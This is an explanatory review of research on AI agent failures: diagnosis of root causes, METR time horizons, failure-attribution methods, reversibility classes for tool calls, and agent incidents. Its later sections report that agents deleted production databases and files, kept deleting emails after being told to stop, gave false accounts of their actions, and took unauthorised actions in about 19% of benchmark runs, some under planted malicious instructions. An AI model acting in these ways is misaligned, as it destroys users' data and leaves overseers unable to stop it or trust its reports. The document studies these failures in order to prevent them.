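If a component's label keeps changing, the program sets it to undecided, which prevents an endless exchange of messages.

Jha and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with an online shop whose database runs out of memory during a flash sale. The memory error looks like the cause, and an agent that stopped there would lead the operators to restart the database. In EoG, the program returns to the database with more evidence, which shows that incoming requests have risen by 30%, and the model relabels the database as a symptom. The new label sends the search back through the processing service and the gateway to the sale.

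The main comparison covered 35 incidents, with three runs each. The scores below are F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of named causes that are correct).

| Model | ReAct, Pass@3 | ReAct, Majority@3 | EoG, Pass@3 | EoG, Majority@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.9 | 8.6 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.6 | 5.7 | 84.1 | 79.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.6 | 28.6 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.6 | 74.3 | 94.5 | 92.1 |

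EoG reduced the gap between the two measures to less than five points for every model. The paper's headline result is a sevenfold average improvement in Majority@3, but the four ratios in that average differ widely. GPT-OSS-120B improved almost fourteenfold from a very low starting score, while Gemini 3 Flash improved by 24%. A team already using a strong model should expect an improvement closer to Gemini 3 Flash's.

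The program was essential. When the researchers instead described the same procedure in the ReAct agent's prompt, GPT-5.1's Majority@3 recall was 2.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 scored zero. The directed search contributed more than belief revision. GPT-5.1's Majority@3 recall was 11.4% with ReAct, 82.9% with the directed search alone and 88.6% with revision added. Weaker models gained more from revision, by up to 64%.

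Some of EoG's advantage may have other sources. Its prompts contain detailed advice on diagnosing this kind of fault, and its model calls use a temperature of zero, which by itself makes runs more alike. Another model graded the answers. With GPT-5.1, EoG also read more than twice as many tokens as ReAct, although it read fewer with Gemini 3 Flash.

The design needs a map of dependencies. IT departments often have one, but a researcher investigating an open question does not. The design also cannot guarantee that the model labels a component correctly, but it limits each judgment to a small amount of evidence and makes the model look again when the evidence changes.

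### How long a task can agents finish?

The steps in a real job are hard to count, so METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's statistical model predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon refers to the person's working time, and the agent itself usually works for much less.

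METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR's original method fits a curve for the probability $P(t)$ that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$\ln\left(\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

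At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The 80% horizon is shorter by an amount that depends on the slope $\beta$. The compounding formula instead fixes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon at $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or 0.32.

*BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts human completion times from model performance, reports a result that agrees with the formula. It gives leading models a horizon of about two hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%, a ratio of one third. But the time a task takes a person is a poor substitute for a count of equally risky steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to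 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) similarly treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as explanations of how a model fails.

Success also depends heavily on the particular task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have given the same result in all six attempts. Rerunning the agent would therefore help with some tasks but not others.

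The same pattern appears on longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours, but solved only four reliably. Because there were so few long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the model's 50% time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's chart ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, so it leaves out later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), relaying a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, a level forecasters had not expected until the end of the year. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the task set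 as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already solve most of it.

An agent that works unsupervised may need a success rate far higher than 80%. Under the compounding formula, an agent with a two-hour horizon at a 50% success rate would have a 104-second horizon at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar upward trend.

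Everyday work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders assess the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

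## How do investigators find the step that caused a failure?

Suppose a manager asks an agent for the average delivery time for orders placed in March. The agent can query the company's database and write to a report. The true average is 3.4 days.

| Step | Action | Observation | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the table `deliveries` | Error: no such table | The model guessed the name |
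| 2 | List the tables | The right table is `orders` | Nothing; the agent repairs its mistake |
| 3 | Request the March orders | 100 orders, the first page of 640 | The model takes one page for the whole month |
| 4 | Average the delivery times | 2.1 days | Correct arithmetic on incomplete data |
| 5 | Repeat the calculation as a check | 2.1 days | The check uses the same 100 orders |
| 6 | Write "2.1 days" in the report | Saved | The wrong figure reaches the manager |

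Step 3 caused the run to fail, although nothing looked wrong there. The failure shows at step 6, but the agent wrote the report as planned. The only error message is at step 1, and that mistake did no harm.

The root-cause step is the earliest step whose correction would have let a failed run succeed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this definition. Let $\tau^{(i)}$ be the run that would follow if a correct action replaced the one at step $i$. The root-cause step is then

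$$i^* = \min\{\, i : \tau^{(i)} \text{ succeeds} \,\}$$

The definition takes the earliest step because several may qualify. In this run, a better check at step 5 would also have prevented the failure. *DeFA* (2026) also requires that a correct alternative was feasible at that point. In its example, the cause is step 16, where an agent compares two film rankings, rather than step 12, where it retrieves the table of rankings, or step 19, where it reports a count.

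### Rival definitions

| Definition | Step in the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First error | 1 | Includes mistakes that the agent repairs |
| First unrecovered error | 3 | Someone must judge whether the agent recovered |
| Earliest step whose correction changes the outcome | 3 | Depends on a run that never took place |

The last two definitions can give different answers when errors combine. If the agent had also used the wrong formula at step 4, step 3 would still be the first unrecovered error, but fetching all 640 orders there would not have saved the run. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object to the third definition for this reason, and because annotators usually cannot rerun the agent from a corrected step. They instead label every contributing error that the agent never corrected.

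The choice of definition can change which step is labelled as the cause. Who&When, a widely used collection of 184 failed runs, typically marks the first step where a mistake may have occurred. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead look for the first unrecovered error, and they describe a run in which the two labels differ. The agent recovered from the error marked in Who&When by switching from a web browser to a file reader, and failed only after it later invented a file path. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that labels based on first errors become less useful as agents get better at repairing their own mistakes.

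Some failures have no single harmful step. For *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the action that made success impossible. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained such an action. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the customer's request was still achievable. The share depends heavily on the agent and the task, and was 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telephone-company tasks.

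### A judge that reads the whole record

The simplest method is to give a model the full record of a run and a list of error types, and ask it to locate the errors. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *TRAIL* on 148 runs by a research agent and a programming agent. For each error, the model had to return the location, type, supporting evidence and severity.

This method needs no information about the tools beyond what the record contains, but the records are very long. The research agent's records averaged 287,000 tokens and the programming agent's averaged 617,000, as counted for GPT-4.1. The longest record had 7.5 million tokens, and GPT-4.1 can process only one million at once.

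Judging each step separately avoids this limit. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Deepchecks that scores most aspects of each model call and tool call from 1 to 5. It also scores the run as a whole, because some problems only appear over many steps. One agent had to find two airflow figures from a YouTube video and made them up. The step scores revealed the made-up figures and a malformed tool call, but only the whole-run scores revealed the poor searching and the repeated failed attempts.

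### Checking each step against constraints

AgentRx, the Microsoft system that Barke and colleagues built, gives the judge a list of broken rules to use as evidence. It needs the failed run, the tools' schemas and any written policy for the task.

1. A program converts the record into a standard format.
2. A model writes general constraints from the schemas and the policy, and further constraints from the request and the steps so far.
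3. The system tests each constraint at the steps where it applies. Ordinary code checks matters such as required fields, and a model checks those that depend on meaning.
4. The system logs every violation with its evidence.
5. A judge reads the run, the log and a checklist of failure types. It names the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure, but it can overrule the log.

In one run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the tool's response, and the count did not match the agent's. A similar constraint at step 3 of the delivery example could compare the 100 orders received with the 640 that exist.

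Even when a violation is real, the judge can blame the wrong step. In another run, an agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work on that basis. The judge blamed a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

### Tracing errors back through dependencies

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) traces an error back through the steps that supplied its input. The method needs a record that shows which step used which result, and scoring instructions for each type of step, such as planning or choosing a tool.

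1. A program draws a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it relied on. It unrolls repeated attempts into a sequence, so the graph has no cycles.
2. A judge scores the steps in order, from 1 to 5, given the input each one received.
3. If a step scores below the threshold, the program looks at the steps directly before it in the graph.
4. If any of those also failed, the program marks the error as inherited from the one with the lowest score. Otherwise it marks the current step as the root cause.

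Across 450 test cases, 63% of the failed steps had inherited their error from an earlier step. But the method depends on an unbroken chain of low scores. In the delivery example, a judge could reasonably pass step 4, because the agent correctly averaged the figures it had. If the judge also passed step 5 and failed step 6, the program would identify step 6 as the root cause. Long chains accounted for 33% of the system's wrong attributions, and causes that scored just above the threshold accounted for another 26%.

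Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, trace claims instead of scores. Their system, DRIFT, lists the claims an agent relied on, checks whether the record supports each one, and finds later steps that reused unsupported claims. It needs only the question and the text of the run. Tracing claims suits research agents because they try many false leads, which do no harm unless the agent starts treating one as established.

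### How accurate are the diagnoses?

Researchers measure accuracy against human labels, so the labels must be consistent. Cohen's kappa measures how often two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

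| Test set | Labelled runs | Human agreement | What the system must find | Simpler method (%) | Structured method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, research agent | 148 in both TRAIL sets | Reviewers changed 5.3% of the segments they checked | Location and type of an error | 14.6 | 61.6 |
| TRAIL, programming agent | See above | Reviewers changed 5.6% | Location and type of an error | 1.4 | 63.8 |
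| AgentRx | 170 | κ = 0.89, on 30 runs | First unrecovered error | 29.9–80.2 | 36.4–82.5 |
| DRIFT's test set | 1,000 | Two experts reviewed each run | First faulty segment | 10.3–15.7 | 19.9–24.1 |
| AgentEval | 150 | κ = 0.74 | Root-cause step | 38 | 72 |

The simpler method is a judge that reads the whole record, except in AgentEval, where a judge scored each step without the graph. The rows measure different things, so they are not a ranking.

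The TRAIL scores come from Madvil and colleagues' tests in May 2026, with GPT-5.4 as the judge in both columns. When Deshpande and colleagues published the benchmark in 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% and 5.0%. GPT-5.4 did no better when it read the whole record, so most of the improvement came from judging steps separately. The 2026 scores may overstate how well the new system works, because they give the share of its reported errors that match a human label and ignore the errors it missed. Its lead over the whole-record judge was much smaller on a measure of error types that also counts missed errors, at 54.7% against 43.4% for the research agent.

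TRAIL's labels are also inconsistent. Madvil and colleagues found a run in which the agent made the same malformed call several times. The annotators placed the error in the tool's response at steps 4 and 5 but in the model's output at steps 6 and 7, so a judge that applied one rule throughout would lose points.

AgentRx's accuracy varies mostly with the length of the run. It found the exact step in 82.5% of runs by a system that handles cloud incidents, but a typical run there had only three steps. On customer-service runs, which had a median of 36 steps, it found the exact step in 42.7% of runs, compared with 29.9% for the judge alone, a gain of about five runs out of 39. Both AgentRx figures are the best of several settings, and the best result on cloud incidents came from using the checklist without any constraints.

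AgentEval's 72% accuracy is close to the 81% rate at which its human annotators agreed. But its workflows averaged only four to six steps, and its accuracy fell to between 52% and 61% on customer-service and programming runs from outside benchmarks. Guo and colleagues also corrected the output of the supposed root-cause step in 30 failed runs, and the judge's scores for later steps improved in 26 of them. This supports the diagnoses but does not show that the runs would have succeeded.

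Finding the first error in a research agent's work is still very difficult. The runs in Wang and colleagues' test set had 12 segments on average, so a random guess would be right about 8% of the time. Judges reading the whole record were right only 10% to 16% of the time. DRIFT roughly doubled the accuracy of two of the four models and helped the others less. On the 400 hardest runs, DRIFT was right 12% of the time at best.

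A high score for identifying the failed step can be meaningless unless it is compared with the score of a simple rule. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of the failures in three sets of customer-service runs. The agents mostly gave up, and by convention the label marks the step where they gave up. A judge that read the runs scored lower on all three sets, partly because it looked for an earlier cause. When the researchers explained the convention to another judge, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%.

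*RecordRoute* (November 2026) trains a model to locate errors and reports 82% accuracy on task benchmarks that it had not seen in training. On runs from unfamiliar agent programs, its accuracy was 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% that always naming the last step would have scored. A company that builds its own agent should therefore test a diagnostic tool on its own labelled failures before relying on it.

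### Where failure taxonomies agree

A taxonomy gives investigators a common set of names for causes. TRAIL, AgentRx and AgentEval divide failures differently, but their categories largely overlap.

| Kind of failure | TRAIL | AgentRx | AgentEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plan | Goal deviation, poor task orchestration | Plan does not match the user's intent | Misread goal, missing or misordered steps |
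| Bad tool call | Wrong tool, formatting error | Invalid invocation | Wrong tool, wrong parameters |
| Misused information | Misread output, poor context handling | Misread tool output | Lost context |
| Invented information | Hallucination | Invention of new information | Hallucinated output |
| Fault outside the model | API and system errors | System failure | API or tool failure |

The most frequent errors may not be the ones that cause a run to fail. In TRAIL, which counts every error, formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the total. In AgentRx, which classifies only the first unrecovered error, invalid tool calls caused at most 2.2% of failures in any set, while misread tool output caused 20.5% to 34.1%. The agents and tasks differ between the two, but the contrast fits the earlier evidence that agents recover more often when a tool returns an error message.

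Developers can't always tell how to fix a failure from its category, so Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, also record whether the agent, something outside it, or both were responsible. For example, an agent that repeats a failed call because it ignores the error message needs a retry limit and better recovery rules. If the agent is sending valid requests to a service that has changed, developers need to update the connection.

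### What a diagnosis can improve

A diagnosis shows where to restart the agent. If the harness had saved the state after step 2 of the delivery example, the agent could repeat the work from step 3 without searching for the table again. Restarting there would also remove the later errors from the context, which may reduce self-conditioning. Restarting from step 4 would keep the incomplete data, so an earlier restart point is safer when the diagnosis is uncertain.

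Developers can also use repeated diagnoses to decide where to place checks. If many runs fail because the agent mistakes a partial result for a complete one, they can compare the counts after every query, or have the tool report the total, as in Aegis. During a four-month trial of AgentEval, engineers traced 23% of a customer-service agent's failures to a bug that cut off the company's policies when the agent retrieved them. Fixing the bug lowered the failure rate by eight percentage points. The median time to find a cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes, although the first figure comes from a survey and the second from system logs.

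These benefits come after the failure. An error is unrecovered if the agent never repairs it, and nobody can be sure of that until the run ends. AgentRx can check its constraints during a run, but its judge identifies the cause from the finished run.

Someone must also notice that the run failed. Wang and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of successful runs, so an error alone does not prove failure. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares a model's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. If 5% of runs failed and the detector wrongly flagged 10% of good runs, only a quarter of its alerts would be real failures. In the delivery example, the agent gave no warning and its own check matched its answer. A later diagnosis could correct the report, but it could not undo a promise the manager had already made to customers based on the 2.1-day figure.

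## Which actions cannot be undone, and what harm have agents done?

Moving the customer's archive to slower storage would have freed the same 180 GB as deleting it, but the administrator could have reversed only the move. To decide which actions need attention beforehand, an overseer has to know how completely each one can be undone.

### Five classes of reversibility

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes. The examples come from their tests of tools for databases and Git, a program that records the history of a project's files.

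| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Returning to the exact earlier state | Recording a change in the local Git history | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost and an acceptable result | Creating a database table, which the user can remove | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
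| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing Git's draft of the next change, which may differ from the working files | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing restores the state or makes up for the loss | Overwriting database values without a saved copy | Never act without a person's authorisation |

Each class assumes that the call does what the agent requested, so the scheme does not cover malfunctioning tools. If a call has several effects, the most severe one determines the class. An unknown tool goes into R4 by default.

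Reversibility is different from severity. A bank can refund a wrong payment, but the customer may have missed the rent in the meantime.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand contains the complete earlier state.
2. The user already has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help.
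3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The wrong delivery time in the earlier example can meet all three conditions while the report is a private draft. Once the manager has promised customers delivery in 2.1 days, the error no longer meets the third condition, and restoring a saved copy of the report cannot undo the promise.

For the same reason, Waghmare and Sufi put any message intended for outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete it. If a change only triggers a notification as a side effect, they classify the change and ignore the notification. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer rules.

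### A scheme with four classes

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes four classes of action for a related problem, in which a user changes a request while the agent is working on it. The classes are idempotent (no effect on the outside world), reversible, compensable and irreversible. The name "idempotent" is slightly misleading, because it usually means that repeating an action has no further effect, which is true of deleting a file even though the deletion does affect the outside world.

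The table applies both sets of definitions to the same actions.

| Action | Five classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | R0 | Idempotent |
| Editing a private file after saving a copy | R1 | Reversible |
| Booking a ticket that the user can cancel for a fee | R2 | Compensable |
| Changing access rights so that only an administrator can restore them | R3 | No separate class |
| Emailing an outsider | R4 | Compensable, by sending a correction |
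| Deleting the only copy of a file | R4 | Irreversible |

The two schemes differ most on email. Zhai and colleagues ask whether a further action can still satisfy the user's new request. A correction often can if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but it cannot if the email contained a confidential file. The stricter label is therefore safer when a program cannot tell which kind of email the agent is about to send.

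Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of idempotent or reversible tools}}{\text{number of tools available for the task}}$$

The disk agent had one tool for reading, one for moving files and one for deleting them, so its ratio was 2/3. The paper concludes that a run of $n$ actions will contain at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions with unavoidable costs on average, but this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. The formula predicts at least 1.7 such actions in five calls, but four of the disk agent's five calls only read from the server, so at most one could have had such costs.

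Their main conclusion does not depend on this estimate. If an action conflicts with what the user now wants, the agent may reverse it easily, compensate for it at a loss, or be unable to satisfy the request. A better model may avoid the action, but it cannot reduce the loss afterwards. Developers can reduce that loss in advance by giving tools an undo function or leaving irreversible steps until the end.

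### How many tools are irreversible?

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Most of the tools (333) change nothing and are in class R0. Of the other 203, 31 are in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (57%) in R4, the most severe class. The counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool, and the labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance.

The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, but only 75 of the ratings (51%) matched the registry. Another 67 were more severe than the registry's labels and six were less severe. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry labelled R1, the class in which an agent may act without asking, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. Sufi put 65 tools in R4, compared with 34 in the registry.

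The two sets of labels often relied on different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. The 51% does not measure the registry's accuracy, because Sufi, one of its authors, approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI suggested them. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, so it does not represent the whole registry. Even so, a developer who relies on an R1 label should first test whether recovery works.

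Tool developers' own labels are less detailed. MCP lets a developer label a tool as read-only, destructive or able to affect outside systems, but has no label for an action that someone can compensate for. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from the registry's class for 118. For 61 of those, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval.

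### Why the class depends on arguments and setting

The same database tool can read a row or erase a table, depending on the agent's command. Even a command that begins with `SELECT`, which normally reads data, may call a function that changes something, so a program cannot safely treat all such commands as harmless. An AI suggested classifying a tool that searches a web page as R0, but it had overlooked an option that saves the results to a file.

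Whether an action can be undone depends on the setting, even when the arguments are identical. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab without saving and tried to recover the text. Reopening the tab restored a draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. In a rich text editor, which supports formatting, all three browsers lost the draft. The registry classifies closing a tab as R3, but no single label fits all these cases.

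An action's class can also depend on what the agent has already read. Even a request for a web page can carry private data to the site's owner in the address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify any call that can send data out as R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

They applied this rule to recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The rule would have paused the agent before that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguished reading from writing. The stricter rule caught the other 11 because it treated web requests as possible leaks. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. The researchers did not rerun the agent, so they could not measure how it would have behaved after a pause.

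### Restoring a saved copy can erase newer work

Restoring a saved copy is not always safe, because someone may have changed the file since the agent edited it. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit on four versions of a text file, with the same results for each version.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the versions |
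|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Recovers the original | Recovers the original | Recovers the original |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file as it is | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit but left the file identical to the original, so a simple comparison would have indicated success. The same problem occurred in a database, where removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added.

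In one test, a standard Git command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's newer change from the history and left the agent's change in place. Another test began while Git was merging two versions of a project. Undoing the agent's change restored the files but lost Git's record of the merge. The registry had classified this type of change as R1, so that label needs an exception.

The researchers chose these small tests on local files to examine particular claims about recovery. The tests show how an undo can fail, but not how often. The same problem arises in systems that save snapshots automatically whenever people and agents work on the same files.

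### Four incidents

On 25 April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X as lifeof_jer. Crane wrote that the coding program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that Crane blamed the suppliers, while many readers blamed Crane.

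This account comes from one party to the dispute. It includes the agent's written confession, which Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* also covers. The agent wrote the confession after the deletion, when Crane asked for an explanation, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

In the second incident, on 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to". The same process had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. The software apparently dropped the instruction when it condensed the context, and the agent began deleting emails.

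Yue told the agent to stop, but it continued until she reached the computer it was running on. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did. Her question repeated the instruction, so the reply does not show that the instruction was still in the agent's context during the deletions. The account comes from Yue's own posts, and the explanation about the context is an inference.

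The third agent deleted the contents of a working project while trying to remove an old copy of it. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a duplicate of a software project on a Windows computer. The existing script could not update the duplicate, so the agent wrote a new script to delete it first. The duplicate contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The new script followed them into the working project and deleted the files there.

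The script's log listed 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. According to the developer, 7,332 were in the old duplicate and 48,218 were in the live project. The agent reported the damage only after the script had finished. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* notes that the developer has since deleted the original Reddit post.

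The explanation for the fourth case comes from the software's developer, OpenAI. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, whose team there investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files through Codex. The model typically tried to point `HOME`, a setting that tells programs where the user's personal folder is, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

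| Incident | Wrong belief | Permission that allowed it | Missing check | What the user recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | A guess that the agent had not verified, according to its later statement | Access to a hosting service where one call could delete both the data and the backups | A confirmation, and a backup beyond the reach of that call | Unclear; early reports put the loss at three months of data |
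| Yue's inbox | That it could act without waiting | The right to delete emails in a real account | A block in the harness until Yue approved | Not reported |
| 48,000 files | That the links were ordinary folders | The right to run its own scripts on the working disk | A list of the files the script would delete, with their real locations | The local Git history was damaged, and there was no up-to-date remote copy |
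| Personal folders | That `HOME` pointed to a temporary folder | Full access, usually with no sandbox (a restricted area for running commands) | A check of the folder's real location | Not reported |

Watching the agent would have given little protection in the two cases with known times, since a person could hardly read a warning and respond within nine seconds. Asking for approval beforehand might also have failed in the third case, because the danger came from links inside the folder. A request to delete an old duplicate sounds harmless, and a program that checked only the command could have classified the deletion as reversible.

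*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to a production server.

### A study of 290 reports

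For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers removed duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. The table covers the 207 reports of harm or attacks and excludes cases where the answer was unknown.

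| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or corrupted files (44%), deleted them (39%), leaked secrets such as passwords (17%) |
| How did it react? | Continued as if nothing had happened (68%), recognised the harm and apologised (21%), gave a false account (11%) |
| Could the user recover? | Easily (31%), with substantial effort (29%), only partly (17%), not at all (23%) |

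The loss was at least partly permanent in 40% of the cases with a known outcome. In 42% of reports, the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder.

Many of the 290 reports had more than one cause. The model contributed to 168, limits or faults in the harness to 218, and the user's review of the agent's actions to 105. In 28 cases, the harness had removed the user's instruction from the context to save space, which is also the suggested explanation for what happened to Yue's inbox. A model that followed instructions more reliably would not have solved this problem, because the instruction was no longer in its context.

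The harness may rank first partly because the sample includes reports of weaknesses, such as a way around a safety setting, even if no agent has yet caused harm. When users contributed, it was often by approving everything automatically, which was a cause in 80 reports and is related to approval fatigue.

### Why incident reports give no failure rate

Let $n$ be the number of runs, $h$ the share that cause harm and $q$ the share of harmful runs that someone reports. The number of reports is then

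$$N = n \times h \times q$$

Researchers can count the reports, $N$, but usually don't know the number of runs, the share of runs that cause harm, or the share of harmful runs that people report. If people report a tenth of harmful runs, 100 reports could come from a million runs with harm in one of every 1,000, or from 100 million runs with harm in one of every 100,000. For the same reason, Zhong and colleagues' 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex do not show which is safer. The difference may only reflect how many people use each program.

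The 40% estimate of how often harm is permanent may also be too high, because people are more likely to report a lost database than a file they restored in a minute. Leaks that nobody notices may never be reported.

Some reports of harm by agents are wrong. A developer blamed Claude Code for repeatedly destroying unsaved changes, but according to an update posted on Hacker News, the cause was a tool the developer had built. News coverage can add errors. The summary of Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied only the model.

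### How often do agents exceed their authority?

The agent that deleted 48,000 files made a technical mistake while doing what the developer had asked. In other cases, an agent correctly carries out an action that the user never authorised. This is overreach if no attacker is involved. Researchers can measure how often it happens in a test because they know the total number of runs.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands 44 documented cases into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. Each task has an instruction, criteria for success and a list of actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the agent may read a forum to diagnose a programming error but may not post from the user's account.

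The test environment made it possible for the agent to take unauthorised actions, but the agent could always finish the task without them. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the results, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with 97% of its judgments about authorisation.

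Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same harness. Runs that completed the task included an unauthorised action about as often (19.1%) as runs overall.

| Comparison | Unauthorised action (% of runs) | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3 or 19.1 | No |
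| Action with or without direct harm | 17.9 or 20.8 | No |
| Ordinary pressure or planted malicious instruction | 23.5 or 17.6 | Yes |
| Agent asked the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0 or 21.6 | Yes |

The second and third comparisons used matched pairs of tasks. The overall 19.2% is not purely a rate of overreach, because some tasks contained malicious instructions. But attacks do not explain the problem, since in the third comparison ordinary pressures in the instructions or surroundings led to more unauthorised actions than the attacks did.

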